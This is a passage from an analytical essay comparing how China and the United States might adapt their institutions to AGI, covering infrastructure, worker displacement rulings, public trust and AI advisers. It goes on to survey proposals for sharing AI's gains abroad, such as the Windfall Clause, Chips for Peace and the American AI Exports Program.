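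A government that fails to act could lose much of the gain from AGI, either to a backlash from workers or to outdated rules. For example, hospitals may have to keep paying doctors to sign prescriptions that an AI has checked, because the law still requires it. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, a report on a conference at Perry World House, Henry and Shattuck warn that uneven gains could cause enough disruption at home to undermine a country's gains abroad. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, Sam Hammond says he expects AGI to change institutions about as much as earlier technological transitions did.

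### Engineers and lawyers

The technology analyst Dan Wang (2025) compares the two countries' ability to change in *Empire of Engineers*, an excerpt from his book *Breakneck*. He calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society". In 2002 all nine members of China's top leadership body had trained as engineers, and since 1980 China has built highways totalling twice the length of the American system. Wang thinks the American elite, made up mostly of lawyers, excels at obstruction. He says that, to a first approximation, only the 24 men of the Politburo take part in Chinese politics, and that once they settle a strategy, officials only have to work out the details.

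This makes China sound more centralised than it is. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in another interview with the Center for Humane Technology, says the biggest American misconception is that Xi personally dictates AI policy. Senior leaders can stop anything they dislike, but they have no opinion on most details. Sheehan traces the ideas in Chinese regulations to the people who proposed them. When officials wanted to regulate deepfakes, the technology company Tencent promoted the more flattering term "deep synthesis", which became the title of the regulation.

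Much of China's institutional change starts in cities and provinces, which try out a rule before Beijing decides whether to extend it. In 2022 Shenzhen became the first Chinese city to set out in law who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. The person in the driving seat is responsible, or the car's owner or operator if there is no driver. American states experiment too, and Arizona and California allowed driverless taxis early. But the Chinese government can more easily make a successful local rule national, because Arizona can't make Ohio copy its rules and Congress often doesn't act.

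Wu, a critic of *Breakneck*, sees engineering and law as things a country needs together. A company building a power station wants quick planning approval, but it also wants to be sure that the government won't confiscate the station. Wang himself wants each country to borrow from the other, with America becoming 20% more engineering-minded and China 50% more lawyerly (Conversations with Tyler, *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other*).

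### Building quickly

Electric cars are China's best example of a whole system changing together. The government began subsidising them in pilot cities in 2009, and it also changed rules. Shanghai gave buyers free number plates when a plate for a petrol car cost around 90,000 yuan at auction, and national rules pushed carmakers to produce more electric models. Chinese factories' sales of electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles rose from about 1.4 million in 2020 to nearly 13 million in 2024. China overtook Japan as the largest car exporter in 2023, according to Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom*.

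The shift to electric cars left carmakers with the overcapacity and thin profits found in much of Chinese industry. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that Beijing accepts them because spare capacity makes China less dependent on the United States. Electric cars are an easier test than AGI, though. The shift took more than a decade and mostly required people to buy a different car, while AGI could require tens of millions of people to give up their occupations.

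Getting permission to build a power line in the United States can take many years. The developers of SunZia, an 885-kilometre line from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006, won federal approval in 2015 and started building in 2023. China built a line from Xinjiang to Anhui, almost four times as long and with four times the capacity, between 2016 and 2019. Those dates leave out the years of planning before construction, so the difference in speed is somewhat smaller than they suggest. The delays to SunZia also involved local objections. Two Native American nations sued over the damage the line would do to a valley they regard as sacred, and people in Xinjiang had no comparable way to object.

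Opposition to data centres follows the same pattern. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents complained about its use of water and electricity. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits. Because authority is fragmented, opponents could block the project in one jurisdiction, but the developer could seek approval in another. American rules can also change through the courts. In 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the environmental reviews that federal agencies must carry out before approving a project.

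Researchers at Forethought think this difference could matter far more after AGI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that authoritarian states might build industry faster because they can make their people save more and can ignore environmental objections. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

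*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the growth might begin. AI would first direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones and get instructions as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double each worker's output, that better-run factories could triple it, and that moving office workers into manual jobs could double output again, for a total gain of roughly tenfold. Robots that build robots would come next, and their number might double about once a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

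The first of these stages needs no new machines, so its speed would depend heavily on rules and people's willingness to cooperate. Workers would have to accept constant monitoring, and office workers would have to accept factory jobs. The Chinese government could probably impose this sooner than the American one could. But Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note. Saving more also helps only if the money is invested usefully. China already invests about 40% of its output, nearly twice the American share, and much of that has gone into flats that nobody wants to buy.

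### Noticing mistakes

The Chinese government's speed is an advantage only when it chooses the right policy. Zero-COVID, the policy of stopping every outbreak with lockdowns and mass testing, kept deaths very low at first, but the government held on to it after the virus had become too contagious to contain. In late November 2022, protests broke out in several cities after a deadly fire in a locked-down part of Urumqi, and on 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

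China therefore reversed its largest policy in about two weeks, before it was ready. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster, and regulators had never approved the more effective foreign vaccines for general use. The government reported about 83,000 hospital deaths by early February, but researchers in the United States later estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in the first two months after the reversal. The exit shows that Beijing can change course very fast, but also that it can spend a year failing to prepare for a change other countries had already made.

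Control of information makes such mistakes harder to see. In June 2023 unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3%, and China's statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure. It resumed in January 2024 with a new method that leaves out students, and even by that measure the rate was 18.9% in August 2025. Young people would probably be among the first to suffer if AI replaced junior office workers, and hiding the number would make it harder for researchers and local officials to tell how bad the problem is.

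Investors face a related risk, as do the founders of Chinese AI companies. In 2021 Xi cracked down on consumer technology companies, and Wang says their market value fell by a trillion dollars within months. The leadership wanted talent and money to move into chips and aviation, and took years to understand how badly it had frightened entrepreneurs.

None of this stopped China from innovating. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) reports that observers 20 years ago thought an authoritarian country could not compete with the United States in technology. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that advanced AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they rule by threats and nobody can threaten software into obeying. But democracies also enforce their laws with punishments, and both kinds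 of state can punish the people who own and run the software.

The American counterpart to zero-COVID is Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020. The government agreed to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, companies built factories while their trials were still running, and federal law shielded them from most lawsuits. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December. In seven months the United States changed licensing, liability and public purchasing for one product, relying on the private companies and deep capital markets it already had.

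Warp Speed was an emergency programme with a single goal and a product that few officials had reason to block. The same government had failed on testing a few months earlier, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) produced a faulty test while federal rules kept other laboratories from using their own. American journalists and scientists exposed that failure within weeks, and voters could punish it in November. Elections are much slower than the press, however. ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* reports Davidson's warning that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed. If AI compressed decades of change into a few years, most of it could happen between two presidential elections.

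### Supporting people who lose their work

Neither country is well prepared to support millions of displaced workers. Wang describes China's safety net as threadbare. The household registration system, or *hukou*, ties many people's schooling and health care to their home town, so a migrant who loses a factory job in Shenzhen may have to go home to get help. Unemployment insurance lasts up to two years but pays less than the minimum wage, and many migrants don't have it. The pension for rural and informal workers averages roughly 200 yuan a month, about $30.

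Unemployment benefits in the United States vary by state. In 2025 Florida paid at most $275 a week for up to 12 weeks. The main federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition stopped taking new applicants in 2022 because Congress did not renew it. No equivalent exists for people who lose their jobs to AI.

The United States has nonetheless shown that it can pay people quickly. In March 2020 Congress agreed to send most adults $1,200 and add $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and the first payments arrived within weeks. Lawmakers chose a flat $600 partly because many states' computer systems were too old to calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. The extra payments ended in 2021. China gave households far less direct help during the pandemic and relied more on supporting employers. After AGI the need would be permanent, and an American programme that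 Congress had to renew every year or two would be an unreliable source of income.

Chinese courts have begun to make companies bear more of the cost of replacing workers with AI. *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (eHangzhou, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a Hangzhou court ruled for a worker surnamed Zhou, who had checked the answers of AI models for a technology company. When AI took over his tasks, the company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000. He refused, and the company dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan, slightly more than a year's salary. He asked for more and won in arbitration, in a district court and on appeal.

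The Hangzhou court had to interpret a clause that lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances". It held that this covers events such as a merger or a relocation, but not adopting AI. It also said that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress, Fortune (2026) reports. In an earlier dispute over a map-data worker, a Beijing arbitration panel reasoned that a company which chooses AI to stay competitive can't shift the risk onto its staff, according to eHangzhou.

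These rulings protect people who already have formal jobs. If dismissing workers is expensive, companies can hire fewer of them, which would hurt unemployed young people. Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, adds that weak profits are giving Chinese companies more reason to cut costs. Severance also works only while most companies can afford it. If AGI replaced half of a firm's staff and a price war wiped out the savings, the firm could not pay severance even if a court ordered it to.

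*Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025 because he thought it "overly broad". A year later he signed a narrower bill. It forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone by relying solely on an automated system. If they rely mainly on one, a person must confirm the result from other evidence. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and labels an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the company can't use the software's conclusion. That article gives the law's start date as 1 January 2027, but National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* gives 1 July.

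The law covers dismissals decided by a machine, whereas Zhou lost his job because a machine did his work. A second new law covers cases like his, but only when they are part of a mass layoff. The company must give details of the jobs it is automating and put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the letter. It doesn't have to pay anything extra or offer another job. A Californian in Zhou's position would therefore be told why he lost his job but would end up with less money than Zhou.

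The Hangzhou court applied an existing national law, so it needed no new legislation. California's legislature needed two attempts to pass its law, which applies only within the state. When Newsom signed the bills, he blamed the lack of federal leadership, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Trump had ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. But Newsom's earlier veto was useful because his objections were public and the second bill answered some of them. The Hangzhou ruling came with no comparable debate about whether the rule would reduce hiring.

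### What the public thinks of AI

People in China are much more positive about AI than Americans are. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China, and 39% in the United States, said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. Henry and Shattuck count public trust among China's advantages in spreading AI. Selina Xu, a technology analyst who took part in the interview with Sheehan, describes children and grandparents shaking hands with robots at an AI conference in Shanghai.

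The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are richer, better educated and more urban than the general population. Some people may also hesitate to criticise something their government promotes. Neither survey asked whether people would accept losing their own job to AI. Chinese trust developed over decades when new technology usually came with higher pay, and it might not last if new technology starts to lower pay.

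American distrust makes it harder to build data centres and easier to pass laws like California's. It could also slow adoption, which would cost money. But early public objections give a government some warning, and Chinese officials may get that warning only when people protest in the streets, as happened in November 2022.

### Whether governments would take AI's advice

AI might improve governments as well as burden them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that officials, scientists and voters do cognitive work, which is what AI is best at. His example is COVID-19, when local officials in Wuhan may have held back news of the first cases for fear of being blamed. An AI adviser that read hospital reports and newspapers could have warned leaders in Beijing of the likely harm to the country and the party. Another could have advised the local officials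 to report the outbreak, and they could have cited its advice if anyone blamed them.

Shulman thinks AI advisers would also have told the White House to overrule the CDC on testing and to spend at least ten times as much on Warp Speed. He expects leaders to listen because they want results and their own people could build or audit the system. Even 5% of voters could decide elections if they took good advice about which party would leave them better off.

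His argument works best where the problem was missing information, as in Wuhan, and less well for the other cases. Chinese officials published the low booster rates among the elderly in 2022, so the leadership did not need an AI to learn that the country was unprepared. Officials in Washington already know that power lines take too long to build, and an AI adviser can't remove a county's right to reject them, though it might help by designing a compensation deal that the county would accept.

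Trust is another problem. Shulman asks why anyone would believe ChatGPT if it recommended a regulation that happened to favour OpenAI. In China the difficulty is political. Since 2023, regulations have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The leaders could build an uncensored adviser for themselves, but it would still depend on reports from officials who have reasons to lie. Shulman also worries that a regime might use AI to make its officials more loyal and end up with leaders who believe its propaganda. He notes that Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking much of it was terrible, and a good enough loyalty test would have kept him out.

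Americans could ignore good advice too, because many people would choose an AI that agreed with their party. But they could ask several companies' models the same question, and newspapers could print the answers when the president's decision contradicted them. The Chinese system would probably act faster on advice that its leaders had no strong feelings about, such as how to schedule freight trains or where to build hospitals. An American president might reject advice that his own policy had failed, but he could not easily stop his opponents from reading it out on television.

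## Whether the leading country would share the gains

Competition between AI companies spreads some of the gains abroad whether or not any government wants it to. If one country got far enough ahead to escape that competition, everyone else would depend on what it chose to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, divides what a leader could share into access to finished models, the resources for building models (mainly compute and know-how), and money.

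### What a leader would give away, and why

Access to AI is the easiest gain to share because the seller benefits too. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a standard $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription would take at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India at 399 rupees a month, less than $5, and it later offered Indians a free year. OpenAI wanted to win customers, and the US government gains influence when Indians rely on an American service. OpenAI or the US government could also end the service at any time.

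Compute and know-how would let a country build its own models, so a leader is warier of sharing them than of sharing access to AI. When it does share them, it is usually to build alliances, since a partner that gets American chips has a reason to keep them away from China. CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States keep helping the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia build data centres, with safeguards to stop either country overtaking it in compute. It also recommends supporting useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute.

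Money is the most useful form of sharing for the recipient, who can spend it on anything, but it brings the leading country the least in return. Conscience is a weak motive for governments. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries met the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income as aid, according to Dennis and colleagues.

A leader might instead share the gains out of fear, because a rival that expects to lose everything has more reason to race or to sabotage the leader's data centres. In the simple race game described earlier, without the risk of disaster, a country that races alone gets 9 and the other gets nothing. If the winner had to hand over part of the 9, both countries would do better by holding back only if that part was more than 4, so a token share would not change what either country does. The rival would also have to believe the promise, even though the winner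 would have little left to fear by the time it had to keep it.

Sharing technology could make the race worse. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing narrows the gap and gives the country behind a better chance of winning, so a country that would have stayed out decides to race.

### The Windfall Clause

The best-developed proposal for sharing money is aimed at companies. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, before any of them expects to earn such profits. As with income tax, higher bands of profit have higher rates, but the bands are set as fractions of world output, so the clause takes effect only if a company's profits become huge relative to the world economy.

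Their example is a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Band of profit, as a share of world output | Profit in the band | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

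The company keeps about 90% of its profit. The other roughly 10% would come to about $700 for each of the nearly 700 million people who now live in extreme poverty, or about $50 each if it were split equally among a world population of ten billion.

At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit and only $1 billion on a profit of $220 billion. Nvidia's $72.9 billion profit in the year to January 2025 would have triggered no payment. The threshold is deliberately high because companies are more likely to sign away money they don't expect to earn. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that signing would cost a company with a 1% chance of reaching the profits in their example about $650 million in present value. Their stated assumptions, with payments starting in 2060 and discounted at 10% a year, give a figure closer to $1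 billion. Either amount is small for a large technology company. For comparison, the drug company Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million that year.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing the profits may be better overall than a windfall clause, but they note that a clause needs the agreement of individual companies, not of a political majority, and that it can send money abroad. A US tax on OpenAI would go to the US Treasury, and Congress would decide how much of it, if any, reached Ethiopia.

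The worry that companies would find a way out is harder to answer. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and gave anything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025 because investors disliked it, before the arrangement had paid out anything. The non-profit instead received a stake of about 26% and promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from AI's risks. That is far more than the Windfall Clause would have raised by now, so the public may not have lost by the change. But it shows that a company can renegotiate such a promise just as it becomes valuable. Dennis and colleagues think companies would be more likely to pay if the commitment were legally binding from the start.

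### Chips for Peace

Governments could trade a share of the gains for something they want. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to a system that helps countries with civilian nuclear power and tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits (especially with poorer members), and cooperating on export controls so that non-members could not undercut them.

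The commitments are meant to support one another. A poor country accepts safety rules and export controls in return for benefits such as subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training or cash. A member that broke the rules could lose its supply of chips and models. O'Keefe thinks the threat is credible because the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

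A recipient might take the chips and the model parameters and then leave the agreement. O'Keefe acknowledges this problem and says it is hard to design benefits that strengthen the recipients and yet survive their defection. A recipient that can only use a model on the leader's servers remains open to blackmail, while one that has the parameters can leave. Chips may be the best compromise, since they keep working for years after a dispute but eventually need replacing. O'Keefe also proposes that recipients help write the terms from the beginning.

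He also acknowledges that the nuclear comparison is imperfect. Highly enriched uranium has few peaceful uses, while AI chips have many, and nobody knows whether inspectors could, at an acceptable cost, check how countries use their chips.

### Amodei's coalition

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposes that democracies share AI's benefits with other countries in return for support in promoting democracy. Democracies would first secure a lead by controlling the chip supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying their adversaries key resources. They would use that lead to gain military superiority while offering the benefits to more and more countries. Amodei hopes the remaining adversaries would become so isolated that they would do better to stop competing and accept the offer themselves.

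The physicist Max Tegmark thinks this strategy, which Amodei calls an "entente", would end with AI that no country could control, in which case the coalition would have nothing to share. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei replied to the general worry about racing. He said that if the two countries are evenly matched, it will be rational for both to keep advancing the technology, and nothing will stop them. He thinks a lead is safer, but only if the leader uses it to slow down.

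The plan also makes a share of the gains a reward for loyalty. A clinic in a country whose government sided with China, or refused to choose, would get nothing from the coalition. The United States has not limited its partnerships to democracies. Qatar, a monarchy, joined an American-led framework for AI supply chains in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Washington chooses partners mainly for their money, energy and willingness to keep chips from China. Choosing them this way may make the coalition larger, but it removes Amodei's reason for thinking that its victory would spread democracy.

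### What the United States has offered

The main American scheme, the American AI Exports Program, is a sales programme. Trump ordered its creation in July 2025 to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Chinese companies can't take part, and the packages must contain almost no Chinese technology, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026).

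On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department approved the first 33 groups, as IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports. Approved packages go into a catalogue that American officials promote abroad, but foreign buyers still have to order and pay for them. Applications for groups formed around a particular deal opened only on 30 November.

The government's help is mostly faster service. Approved groups get priority in export licensing and federal credit programmes, and support from American diplomats, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Federal credit has been a small source of money for AI so far. Dennis and colleagues report that between January 2020 and September 2023 the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers pay for American AI. Winter-Levy and Tawil warn in *It’s Not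 too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it would add nothing to what other countries already get through trade.

The programme could make more difference where China is competing for the same customer. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* says a proposal is generally stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. A country that Huawei is trying to sell to may therefore get more attention from Washington than a poorer one that no company is pursuing.

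The department announced the 33 groups on the same day as its rule on rented chips, which also tightened controls on chips going to Indonesia and four other countries. Holland & Knight adds that the rule also covers the UAE, except for deals between pre-approved parties, and that chip designers based in Israel will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Israel had joined the American framework only ten months earlier. The rule made the approved export groups' licensing priority more valuable and gave buyers in Indonesia a new reason to deal with them.

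The United States has offered less aid. In 2024 the Biden administration announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries. The Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, in July 2025, though the State Department has since started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

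### What China has offered

China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Brazil and Indonesia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the agreement commits WAICO to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no budget and no duty to supply models or chips.

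The next day, Xi made a more specific promise to provide 5,000 places over five years on AI training courses and seminars for people from developing countries. That averages 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries. He also named the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as partners for future cooperation, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

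Chinese companies have delivered much more than this by publishing open-weight models. They did so for commercial reasons, and neither WAICO nor Xi's promise obliges them to continue.

### The United Nations and India's summit

The United Nations has mostly created forums for discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which distributes money. Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a global fund to help developing countries acquire basic AI skills, data and computing power. The fund would aim to raise $3 billion in voluntary contributions, about 4% of Nvidia's profit in the year to January 2025.

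India hosted the first global AI summit in a developing country in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, and the summit produced a charter on spreading AI widely. Both are voluntary. The Indian companies Reliance and Adani announced the largest investments, planning to put about $110 billion and $100 billion of their own money into data centres and related infrastructure over the following years. If they spend it, Indian companies will own more of the equipment that AI runs on, whatever other governments share.

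Voluntary schemes can work in other fields. Dennis and colleagues cite Gavi, an alliance in which donors subsidise vaccines for poor countries. But vaccinating a child in Malawi doesn't put the donor at a disadvantage, while a government in an AI race may think the money or chips it gives away would help it stay ahead. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important.

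### What other countries can bargain with

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, doubts that other countries should wait for the leading country to be generous. He told 80,000 Hours that, by default, most countries that don't build frontier models will bear all the risks of AI and get very little of the benefit. His *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* defines middle powers as most advanced economies other than the United States and China. He thinks they could get better and cheaper products but lose the power to refuse American demands for land, resources or military bases. He proposes that they control a bottleneck, something that stands between AI progress and its effects in the real world.

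*The Future's Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, repeats the investor Judith Dada's list of bottlenecks that other countries could bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-printing machines, South Korea has high-bandwidth memory, Japan has other chipmaking equipment, Canada and Norway have energy, Germany has industrial data, and Britain has talent and security expertise. No single bottleneck is secure, but together they might get these countries guaranteed access to the best American models.

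However, the American threat would take effect faster than the Dutch one. If the United States cut off Dutch access to its models, Dutch firms would notice the same day. If the Netherlands stopped exporting ASML's machines, American companies could keep using the chips they had, and would feel the full effect only when new factories failed to open. The Dutch threat is therefore serious in a dispute that lasts years, but much less useful in one that lasts weeks. ASML also makes the light source for its best machines in California.

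Energy works faster, because American companies are short of power now. Leicht recommends what he calls compute-for-access deals, in which a country builds data centres quickly and offers them to American companies in return for access to their models. The UAE tried something similar. In May 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement that could have let it import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about a fifth going to the Emirati company G42, according to press reports. Six months later the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000. That is still a lot of compute for a small country, but even a rich partner with land and power to offer can get far less than was announced.

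The alternative is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay, according to Tom Reed, who interviewed him. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada could raise $125 billion a year by spending about 0.4% of their combined output. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, because the United States could offer one country after another a separate deal until too few were left to pay for it. guywj points out that the United States could break up a coalition built on bottlenecks in the same way.

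Poorer countries control fewer bottlenecks in the AI supply chain. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that governments in places such as Brazil and Indonesia could become sources of data, testing grounds or customers for surveillance technology in someone else's AI strategy. Minerals are one source of leverage. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and foreign companies, most of them Chinese, built smelters there to keep their supply. Indonesia gained factories and jobs, though much of the profit goes to the smelters' foreign owners. A country with rare earths could try the same, but it would need a buyer other than China, the main refiner.

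Data gives a government leverage only if companies can't get something similar elsewhere, so decades of linked patient records from a national health service are more useful in a negotiation than ordinary web text. A large market is a more dependable source of leverage. India could offer OpenAI hundreds of millions of potential users, which helps explain the cheap subscription. Ghana can't offer that many users alone, but the African Union could negotiate on behalf of well over a billion people if its members agreed to bargain together.

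### Which lead would give third countries the best terms

The leading country can demand political concessions as well as money for its AI, such as the removal of Huawei equipment or support at the United Nations. But it can demand little of either from a country that could get a model nearly as good from the runner-up.

If the United States were years ahead in AI, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could expect decent terms because they would still have something it needed. Kenya would have to accept whatever terms it was offered, unless American companies competed for its business and their government let them.

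A long Chinese lead would probably hurt American allies most. China is unlikely to get far ahead until it can make advanced chips itself, and by then it would no longer need Dutch machines or South Korean memory. Poor countries might do better, because China can build power stations and data centres cheaply. But they could no longer count on free models once Chinese companies had a lead to protect.

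Third countries have the most bargaining power when the United States and China are nearly level, because each must outbid the other for customers and allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, recommended using chips to strike deals with "geopolitical swing states", which are worth courting only while they might choose China. But countries may not be able to stay uncommitted for long. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, expects that once the United States and China settle on their strategies, they may leave little room for others. Parity also gives the two countries the most reason to race, and third countries would share in any disaster without having had a say.

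A short American lead, like that of 2026, may therefore suit most third countries better than exact parity. Chinese models are close enough to limit what Washington can demand, and the United States has a little more room to be careful. This depends on the lead staying short. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht puts the lag behind the frontier at about four months and expects it to grow, partly because American companies are restricting access to their best models. If he is right, countries that want guaranteed access should negotiate for it now, while they can still threaten to buy from China.
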